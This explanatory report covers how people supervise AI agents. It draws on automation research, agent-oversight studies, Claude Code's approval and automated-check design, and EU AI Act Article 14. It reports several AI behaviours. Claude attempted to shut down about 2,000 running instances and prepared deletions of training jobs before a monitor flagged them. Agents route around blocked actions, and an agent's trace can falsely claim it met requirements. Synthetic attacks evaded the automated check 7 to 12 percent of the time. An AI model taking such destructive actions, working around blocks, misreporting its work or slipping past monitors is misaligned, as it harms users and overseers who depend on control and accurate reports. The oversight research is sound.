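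People who dislike a change are more likely to comment on it, so the thread doesn't show how many users missed having the file names. Anthropic could have learned more by randomly assigning users to one of the two displays and comparing how many tokens Claude spent in the wrong files before someone interrupted it. That would measure whether the names helped people steer Claude, rather than which display they preferred.

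### Stop, pause, resume and ask

Steering also requires a way to step in. The critics valued seeing file names because they could press Escape and redirect Claude before it went further. A warning that a tool has hung is much less useful if the user can only respond by throwing away the whole run.

Pressing a stop button doesn't always stop the work. In MCP, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to act on it, and the task may still finish normally. To reflect this accurately, the button should change first to "Stop requested", and then to "Stopped" only when the server reports the state "cancelled". The distinction hardly matters for an address check, but if the shop owner cancels the upload and starts it again while the first upload is still running, she may end up with every customer on the list twice.

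Neither protocol includes a "paused" state, so the agent's own software has to provide one. The natural time to pause is between steps, after a tool has returned its result and before the model makes its next call, when the software can save the conversation and wait. Pausing mid-step is harder because an outside tool may have no way to suspend its work.

A user can sometimes redirect an agent without stopping the command it is running. In November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that when a background agent receives a message while running a command, the command moves to the background and continues while the agent reads the message. A user who notices a wrong assumption during a long build can correct it without losing the build.

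Resuming after a crash depends on what the client has saved. The MCP specification recommends that clients store task IDs so they can check on those tasks after a restart. Saved IDs also help when work is finished but not displayed, because the server returns the result along with the state "completed". But the server may delete old tasks, so a user who comes back too late may find nothing. Claude Code now shows "Catching up…" while an old cloud session loads its latest messages, which warns the user that the screen may be out of date.

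The agent also has to get the user's attention when it needs an answer. Under the July version of MCP, a tool can return "input_required" with its question, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, said this would let its tools ask for confirmation before running a query that deletes data.

When a system asks the user a question, the question must appear where the user can see it. Until late October 2026, when a tool in a Claude Code cloud session asked the user to fill in a form, the software could cancel the request without showing it. Anthropic then added a card that displays the form and, a few days later, another card for links that tools ask the user to visit.

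For people who don't want to be interrupted, Anthropic added a setting that blocks any action that would need permission and lets the agent carry on. This keeps a task from stalling overnight. But the agent may then look for another way to reach its goal, or finish without an important step, so its final report should list the blocked actions.

### Indicators that only look busy

Some indicators keep moving whether or not the system is doing any work. Claude Code's status words kept changing in the session that a faulty proxy had cut off. The writer Gwern, watching someone else use Claude Code, tried to work out whether "Prognosticating..." meant something different from "Fleeblegurbigating..." and complained that the screen was "distracting me while telling me nothing". Another commenter enjoyed the whimsical words and planned to keep them. MCP's rules for progress updates also use a nonsense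 phrase as their sample message, "Reticulating splines...", which is a loading message from the *SimCity* games.

There is a serious case for some deception of this kind. In a 2013 paper, Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan used the term *benevolent deception* for designs that mislead users to benefit them as well as the developer. One of their examples is an early electronic telephone exchange that put callers through to a wrong number when it failed to connect their calls properly. Callers assumed they had misdialed and tried again, which spared them a confusing error and kept their confidence in the system.

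A similar argument could support a reassuring animation on an AI product. Most waits end normally, so calming the user usually does no harm, and people may value a service more when it appears to be working hard, an effect called the labor illusion. A precise display can also frighten people needlessly. Yocco describes a tester who panicked at the words "Executing trade", which the team then changed to "Verifying sufficient funds".

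But the telephone trick worked because a caller who knew that the exchange had failed would also have hung up and redialed. With an AI agent, the deception can lead the user to do the wrong thing. If the connection is dead, the user should reconnect, but "Pontificating..." suggests that they should wait. The deception is then no longer benevolent, because it wastes the user's time and hides the fact that they need to reconnect.

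In Yocco's example, the new wording is accurate and less alarming if the software really is checking the customer's funds. But if the software is already buying the shares, the customer may think there is still time to cancel. Yocco recommends testing which wording makes people feel safer, but a team should also test whether readers know what they can still stop.

False signals can also make users distrust accurate ones. A user who learns that the moving words mean nothing may ignore the next message, even if it is a real warning that no data has arrived for two minutes.

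Products can avoid this without giving up playful language. The Kagi user's proposed spinner would turn only while text was arriving. Claude Code's words could similarly change only when the software receives new text or a tool result, with a count of the seconds since the last update shown beside them.

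## What did earlier automation show about supervising opaque machines?

Airlines, shipping companies and power stations had people watching automatic equipment decades before anyone had to watch an AI agent. These operators no longer control the process by hand, but they must still notice when the automation goes wrong, work out why and take over. Research on cockpits and control rooms shows that this is hard even for trained crews with the evidence in front of them.

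### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries such as chemical production. Bainbridge argued that a designer who considers people unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is usually to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

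Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency there may be no time for that.

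Monitoring is no easier. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check every decision of a computer that works faster than they do and weighs more factors, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

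Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a fault holds the readings steady until it can't correct any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An AI agent that works around a broken tool creates the same difficulty, because the user may never learn that the tool is broken.

### Norman's case for better feedback

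Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used three aviation incidents to argue that poor feedback caused such problems. Some critics blamed too much automation.

In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. On another flight, a crew member noticed the fuel level dropping in a tank that was not supposed to be supplying the engines. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been turning the control wheel to keep the plane level. Everyone in the cockpit could see the wheel, but the pilots noticed its position only after the crew member raised the alarm. When Norman joined an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer also failed to notice the wheel's position, although he had read the accident report.

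The third incident involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane approached an airport on Cape Cod too low. The first officer said so, and the captain didn't answer. But this captain hardly ever answered and often flew low, so the first officer didn't realize that the captain was incapacitated, and perhaps already dead. The plane crashed. If an AI product normally shows nothing while it works, its user has similar trouble telling when it has stalled.

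Norman then imagined a captain handing the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. As the plane became harder to hold level, the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilots in the first two incidents gave no such warning. Norman thought designers left this feedback out partly because the automation itself works without it.

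He concluded that automation should become either less intelligent or more so. It could already take over from people, but it couldn't handle every abnormal situation or comment on its own work as a colleague would. He wrote that programmers could easily write a warning for one known fault, but nobody knew how to build a system that would recognize a different fault the next time.

### How a cruise ship lost its position

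The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the ship's grounding to a fault that began soon after departure.

The cable to the GPS antenna separated, so the receiver lost its satellite signal. It switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and misses any drift from wind and current. The receiver sounded a brief alarm and showed the letters "DR" on its small screen, but the officers did not notice. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as if they were satellite positions.

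For more than a day, the officers checked the ship's progress using positions from the same receiver the autopilot was using to follow the planned route, so the positions matched the route. The ship also had an independent positioning system, Loran-C, but the officers did not compare its positions with the receiver's.

On the second evening, the chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected a buoy. The target was a different buoy, but he took it as confirmation that the ship was on course. The next officer on watch did not see the next buoy but told the captain he had. Lookouts then reported lights that did not fit the expected position, and later blue and white water ahead. At about 10:25 p.m. the ship ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket and 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

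The board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line included the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system in the probable cause. The officers did check the position repeatedly, but all their checks used the same faulty source. A user makes a similar mistake by asking an agent whether its own work has succeeded.

### Automation surprises and mode errors

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, say an *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. Pilots in their studies asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Crews generally discovered such misunderstandings from the aircraft's movement, for example when it flew through the altitude at which they expected it to level off, and rarely from the displays that showed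 what the automation was doing.

The risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been given a command, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback. All three conditions are common with AI agents.

Many surprises involve *modes*, settings that change what the same control does. A *mode error* occurs when someone takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. In a word processor, the error occurs only when the user acts, but a cockpit system can also change modes by itself, so a pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing.

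Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a 1990 crash at Bangalore. The aircraft had an OPEN DESCENT mode, in which the engines idled and the automation maintained speed by lowering the nose. Pilots could select this mode directly, but it also came on if they entered a lower altitude when the plane was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. The pilot apparently did this without realizing the plane was that close. The automation began a steep descent, and the crew discovered what had happened only 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to save them. This account relies on press coverage, so it is less reliable than the account of the *Royal Majesty*.

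Even a correct display can be easy to misread. In one cockpit that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots used the same window to enter either a descent rate or a descent angle, and 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. Slides by SA Technologies, a consulting company, list this kind of confusion as a possible cause of the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg.

Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not know that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they failed to switch it off. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those followed the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Some pilots who got it wrong could describe the correct settings afterward but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. This suggests that a help page explaining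 an AI product's status messages would not be enough.

Woods and Sarter distinguish the *availability* of data from *observability*, which depends on how much mental work it takes to get meaning from the data. A display with high observability helps people notice things they were not looking for. Woods and Sarter recommend displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next and let the crew spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. They also recommend warnings that build up gradually, because a simple alarm often sounds too early or too late. The accrual failure detector used in computer networks follows a similar principle.

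### Situation awareness

The researcher Mica Endsley divides *situation awareness* into three levels. The bridge of the *Royal Majesty* shows how they differ:

1. **Perception** is noticing the relevant facts, such as the letters "DR" on the receiver.
2. **Comprehension** is understanding what they mean, in this case that the position is only an estimate and may be wrong.
3. **Projection** is anticipating what will happen next, such as the ship drifting toward shallow water.

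In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what happens to this awareness when a machine makes the decisions. Participants worked on a car navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision. The experiment compared five levels of control: the person decided everything, the system recommended a choice, the system acted once the person agreed, the system acted unless the person objected, or the system decided alone. The expert system then failed, and participants had to manage without it.

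After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had been deciding for themselves, and their slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They still knew the facts on the screen but understood less about what those facts meant for the task. Keeping some control reduced this loss of comprehension. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following it.

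If that is right, a user who watches an agent's steps scroll by may know which files it has opened but not whether the work is on track. Asking the user to make some of the decisions might help more than showing extra steps.

The best division of labor is less clear. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a simulated control task. Performance improved most when the machine carried out the chosen actions, but people then recovered less well when the automation failed. People had higher situation awareness when the machine chose between options, which is not fully consistent with the 1995 result. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* also describes the earlier evidence for keeping people partly involved as mixed.

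### Agents that explain their plans

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory based a guide to what a machine should display on Endsley's three levels. The table applies the three levels of their model, *situation awareness-based agent transparency*, to the earlier example of a shop owner whose agent is checking customers' addresses.

| Level | What the agent shows | Invented example |
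|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current action and plan | "Checking addresses, 900 of 1,985. Next: upload." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints on it | "The mailing service rejects lists with too many bad addresses." |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how certain that is | "About 2 minutes left at the usual speed. Some addresses will probably fail." |

Ordinary software can supply most of the first level by recording events. The second is harder for a language model to supply because its stated reasons may not be the real ones, and the third requires a forecast.

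In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model with 30 people who directed simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a backup. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions. The agent showed only level 1 information in one block, levels 1 and 2 in another, and all three levels in the remaining block. Its preferred plan was wrong in three missions per block because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

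As the agent showed more information, participants became better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. They also trusted the agent more and found it easier to use. Neither their workload nor their response time increased. But the agent was wrong three times out of eight, which gave participants a strong reason to read its explanations. The result may not hold for an agent that is wrong once in a hundred.

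Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 such experiments in 2022. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload, but the results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the main display incorporated the extra information. The reviewers considered the effect promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents, but did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored a system. Monitoring is closer to what a user does while waiting for an answer.

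### Why people ignore information they can see

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people perform two manual tasks while an automatic system monitored simulated engine gauges for faults. People could see the gauges throughout, but they caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They did well when watching the system was their only task.

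Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this problem, called *complacency*, in 2010. They concluded that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. A related problem, *automation bias*, leads people to miss something because an automated aid didn't point it out, or to follow the aid when it is wrong.

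The experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* suggest three reasons why people follow wrong advice. Some do not check all the relevant information. Some see evidence against the advice and dismiss it. Others look at the evidence but do not take it in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Displaying the evidence therefore does not ensure that people will use it, and a record that they looked at it would not prove that they understood it.

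John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for *calibrated* trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and those who trust it too little reject it when it would have helped. Trust should also be specific to the task, since a user might have good reason to trust an agent to rename files but not to judge whether a legal clause is safe.

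Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice. Let *f* be the chance that the agent has made a mistake, *c* the time a check takes and *L* the time lost if the mistake goes unnoticed. If a check always finds the mistake, it saves time on average when

*f* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and an unnoticed mistake wastes an hour. Checking is worthwhile if the agent is wrong more than 3.3% of the time, so a user can sensibly skip checking an agent that is wrong 1% of the time. If a better display cuts the check to 20 seconds, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, and the same user should check. But someone who has learned to skip checks on easy tasks may keep skipping them when the agent starts a harder one.

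### From cockpits to AI agents

Most people who use AI agents have had no training comparable to that of pilots or ships' officers. This probably makes supervision harder for them, although their tasks are often easier and less dangerous. They may also be unable to take over the agent's work. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A programmer who has always worked with coding agents may already be in the same position as those later operators, and a shop owner may never have learned to repair the code her agent writes.

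The research on modes only partly applies to AI agents. Engineers can list every mode of a flight system and teach pilots what triggers each one, but no list could cover everything an agent might do next. The software around the agent does have modes, such as one that requires the agent to ask before acting. An update can change these modes, as happened with Claude Code's verbose mode, and users may not notice.

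Agents are easier to supervise than aircraft in flight in one respect, because they can usually pause between steps. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and inexpensive. An agent that stops before deleting data gives its user time to understand the situation, which a pilot taking over from a failing autopilot may not have. Pausing doesn't help if the agent has misjudged which steps are dangerous, or if the user approves every request without reading it.

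The half-hour limit on vigilance applies to people who are trying to watch. Many users start an agent and do something else, so they depend on the product to alert them. A product that is nearly always right may weaken supervision further. Norman later warned, in an essay on self-driving cars, that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it learn to expect it to work.

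Norman's talkative first officer is now much easier to imitate. A language model can write "This connection has failed three times in ten minutes, which is unusual" even if no programmer planned for that fault. Because models also sometimes describe events that did not happen, the software should count the failures itself and show the number beside the message.

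## What happens when people supervise AI agents they cannot follow?

Research on how people supervise AI agents is recent, and most experiments involve a few dozen people or fewer, many of them employees of technology companies. Anthropic's usage records cover far more people but can't show what they understood. Both kinds of evidence suggest that people miss many of an agent's mistakes, even when the information needed to catch them is on the screen.

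### Too long to watch, too short to leave

An AI agent often takes one to a few minutes to complete a turn. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto call this an *agent micro-wait*. Users can't easily predict how long the wait will last or whether the agent will need them before it ends. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company about what they do during these waits. Nearly all of the participants used agents several times a day.

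Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. This sometimes worked, as when one saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the agent's trace illegible, and watching it felt like a waste of time. One participant without a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." Another participant often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

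Eleven also described switching to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They often spent longer on the other activity than they intended. If they opened a second chat to plan their next step, it had no information about the run in progress. They also had to keep checking back, because the agent might finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. Research on complacency found that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, so users who switch away are less able to catch a mistake.

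### A second chat for the wait

Pu and colleagues built a browser extension called Sidecar to give users something useful to do while the agent works. It puts a second chat beside the agent's. A separate model reads the conversation, the agent's trace and the unfinished work. It then lists ideas the user might explore and decisions the agent has made that the user's instructions left open. For example, if an agent building a tool for planning shared dinners chose its own formula for how many dishes guests should bring, Sidecar would point this out. Users can ask questions and draft their next instructions in the second chat, which can't change the agent's work.

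The researchers tested Sidecar with 16 employees of a large technology company. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools. Each participant did one task with Sidecar and one without it, in balanced order, spending about 15 minutes on each. The software logged 119 waits. The median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
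|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented | 6 | 3 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

*The last five rows are median ratings from 1 to 7.*

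Time on the agent's tab doesn't show that people were following the agent, because it included time spent chatting with Sidecar. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code. The interviews are better evidence that Sidecar made people more aware of the agent's work. Six participants said it helped them discover unwanted decisions during the run. One participant realized that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and stepped in. In the session without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen.

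The rating for mental demand doubled. Participants welcomed the extra effort that went into thinking about their task, but they also spent effort interpreting suggestions and relating them to the agent's work. One participant was comfortable thinking a step ahead, but new suggestions kept arriving while they were following up on the last. A designer saw real gaps in an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent.

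These results come from a single one-hour session with assigned tasks, and five participants mentioned the tool's novelty. The researchers compared Sidecar with having nothing extra on the screen, so they can't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the second chat. They also didn't count how many of the agent's errors people caught.

Participants repeatedly asked to be told how long a wait would last. The researchers had tried using a language model to predict this, but stopped because its predictions were inaccurate and usually overestimated the wait. The agents that overestimated their own running times erred in the same direction.

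### How many mistakes do people catch?

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) counted errors. They ran three studies with 12 technology company employees in each. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which browses websites for the user and shows its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

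In the second study, people judged finished tasks using one of three hand-made displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, an explanation with citations that opened the relevant screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. In the third study, 12 new participants compared Magentic-UI's ordinary trace with a version that linked a checklist and assumptions to the trace.

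| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 |
| Explanation with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 |
| Ordinary trace | 13 of 24 (54%) | 22 of 24 |
| Trace linked to requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 (54%) | 24 of 24 |

*Counts worked out from the published percentages and average ratings. The last two rows come from the third study, which used different tasks.*

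People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price from a page, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the misreading. The checklist did best in the second study, but people also spent the most time with it, about nine minutes on each wrong answer. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap between 9 and 15 correct judgments.

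The linked checklist in the third study helped people catch wrong answers faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271 when they caught one. But they caught no more of them, and when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence because they were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist ticked it off.

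These participants knew their job was to look for errors, and they could search the web. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday use, so ordinary users may catch fewer errors.

Asking users to help plan the agent's work may not solve the problem either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Gaole He and colleagues in which doing so did not help users trust the agent to the right degree.

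### Decisions the agent made unasked

The aquarium task also shows a kind of mistake that is hard to find in a record of the agent's actions. Washington residents pay a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption. For a family from Seattle, the total would be wrong even if every step were correct.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to show people the choices an agent could have made instead. The tasks involved data analysis, where several defensible methods can give very different results. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. The estimated effect could be positive or negative depending on reasonable choices, such as which other factors to include.

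The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each gave their own estimate, looked at results the researchers described as AI-generated, and then gave a new estimate. On one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. On another they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each.

The researchers measured deference with a ratio called *weight of advice*:

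weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

The weight people give to the agent's result is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. Seeing alternatives lowered the weight given to an extreme result by about 0.28, a very large effect by the researchers' standard (−0.63). For example, if someone first guesses 2 and the agent reports 10, a weight of 0.7 gives a new estimate of 7.6. Lowering that weight by 0.28 gives an estimate of about 5.4.

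This took people about 138 seconds longer. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, the extra time is justified only if it prevents a one-hour loss more than about 4% of the time. Participants also rated the material 0.67 points more difficult on a nine-point scale and its presentation 0.41 points more demanding. Two thirds still preferred the display with alternatives.

Few people would have thought of the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six people named a specific statistical model or additional factor. Showing nine analyses instead of three lowered deference slightly more, but the difference was uncertain, so three may be enough.

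The experiment probably overstates the usual benefit, because a single typical result would mislead people less than the most extreme one. Experts also prepared the alternatives, whereas an agent might offer poor ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not measure the resources needed to run the extra analyses. For some tasks, an agent can't try every option. For example, it can compare the prices of resident and nonresident tickets, but it shouldn't buy both.

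### Approving almost everything

Coding agents often ask for permission before they act, which gives the user a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, people used this chance less as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

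Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic concluded that experienced users were still supervising but had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but some people interrupt because they are tired of waiting. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since those who disliked the product would have left.

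Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also covers other companies' agents that run on Claude. Humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. Checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, even though more can go wrong in a complex task.

Users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe.

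An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

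The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used an automated check to review actions instead of asking the user about each one.

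Users take more care with plans than with permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Plans arrive less often, and they concern something the user probably has an opinion about. Similarly, Anthropic found that in about 400,000 sessions, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out.

### When the agent is waiting for the person

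Answering all these requests takes time, and an agent can't continue until someone answers. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's staff. By August, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half their work week.

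According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, the researchers drew on agent logs, calendars, staff records and 17 interviews. He and Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, both report that agents in interactive sessions were idle 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the figure as the share of session delays that came from waiting for people, which could be much less time. In a one-hour session with ten minutes of delay, it would be eight minutes. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, supports the first reading, writing that the agents spent more time waiting for people than working.

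In these sessions, the agent is stalled until the user answers its question, which the user may not have seen. A user who assumes the agent is still working will wait for it to finish.

The 80% figure doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose an agent works for six minutes and then needs an answer that takes the user one minute. A user who runs 30 such agents and answers them in turn gets back to each one every 30 minutes, so each agent works for 6 minutes and is idle for 24, or 80% of the time. A user who checks a single agent every half hour also leaves it idle 80% of the time. A better notification would help the second user notice the question sooner, but the first user is overloaded and needs fewer agents or fewer questions.

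Some idle time is harmless. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If employees answered faster just to reduce idle time, they might read less of what they approved.

Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, work the researchers call "meta-work". Fortin, whose company sells a tool for managing agents' requests, reports that by spring 2026 such work made up 22% of an average employee's interactive sessions, up from 10% the previous fall. He describes an engineer who compared supervising agents to babysitting, because a child who wants a juice box opened can sound as alarmed as one who is hurt. A list of waiting agents has the same problem if it doesn't show which questions are urgent.

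Hochstein connects the study to a central idea from 1980s automation research, that new automation gives people different work rather than less. At Anthropic, some of the new work is keeping track of the agents.

### Watch the work, check the result or use another model?

People disagree about where a supervisor's limited attention should go. Some want to watch the agent as it works, including the Claude Code users who objected to losing file names. Watching let some Sidecar participants catch unwanted decisions mid-run, and an early correction can save time and money. But watching gets harder when agents write more than people can read, and the flowchart results suggest that a sensible-looking process can make a wrong answer more convincing.

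Others prefer to check plans, finished results and a few points in between. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage when asked to review one. Checking this way would also mean fewer interruptions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls on its developer platform had effects that couldn't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only about those calls would stop about four times in 500.

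Checking results has weaknesses too. In the Magentic-UI experiments, people missed between a third and three fifths of the wrong answers, even though they were looking for them. A check at the end also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong files. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone sees it.

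A third approach is to have another model monitor the agent. Claude Code's automated check reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic ran the check on the same dangerous commands that the testers saw.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
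|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

*Worked out from Anthropic's totals.*

The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). Of the 116 it allowed, the testers caught only six. Adding a person who read every request as carelessly as these testers did would therefore have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Anthropic also describes cases from its own offices. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 running software instances and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

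But a check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of dangerous commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its check blocked safe ones in this experiment. The company also compared real sessions. Among those its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so differences in the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

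The check can also miss attacks designed to get past it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work, and the check missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the check, it still missed 7%.

An automated check for dangerous actions won't catch an ordinary misunderstanding. Buying aquarium tickets at the wrong residency rate is neither destructive nor suspicious, and another model may not have information about where the family lives. This is a reason to divide the checking by type of mistake. The automated check is better than a tired person at spotting a dangerous command, and the user is the best judge of an assumption about what they wanted. If a test can show whether the result is right, nobody needs to judge the agent's process.

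In an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu explained how the team gradually introduced automated review of its own code. At first, people reviewed every change. Over more than six months, the team stopped human review only for parts of the product where the automated reviewer was already catching all the problems. When a faulty change causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests that the reviewer must pass. A named person still reviews every change to the most critical code. Most individual users have no such record of past errors, so they have less basis for deciding which checks they can safely drop.

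### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Providers can build them into the system or specify measures for the organization that uses it. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

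- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

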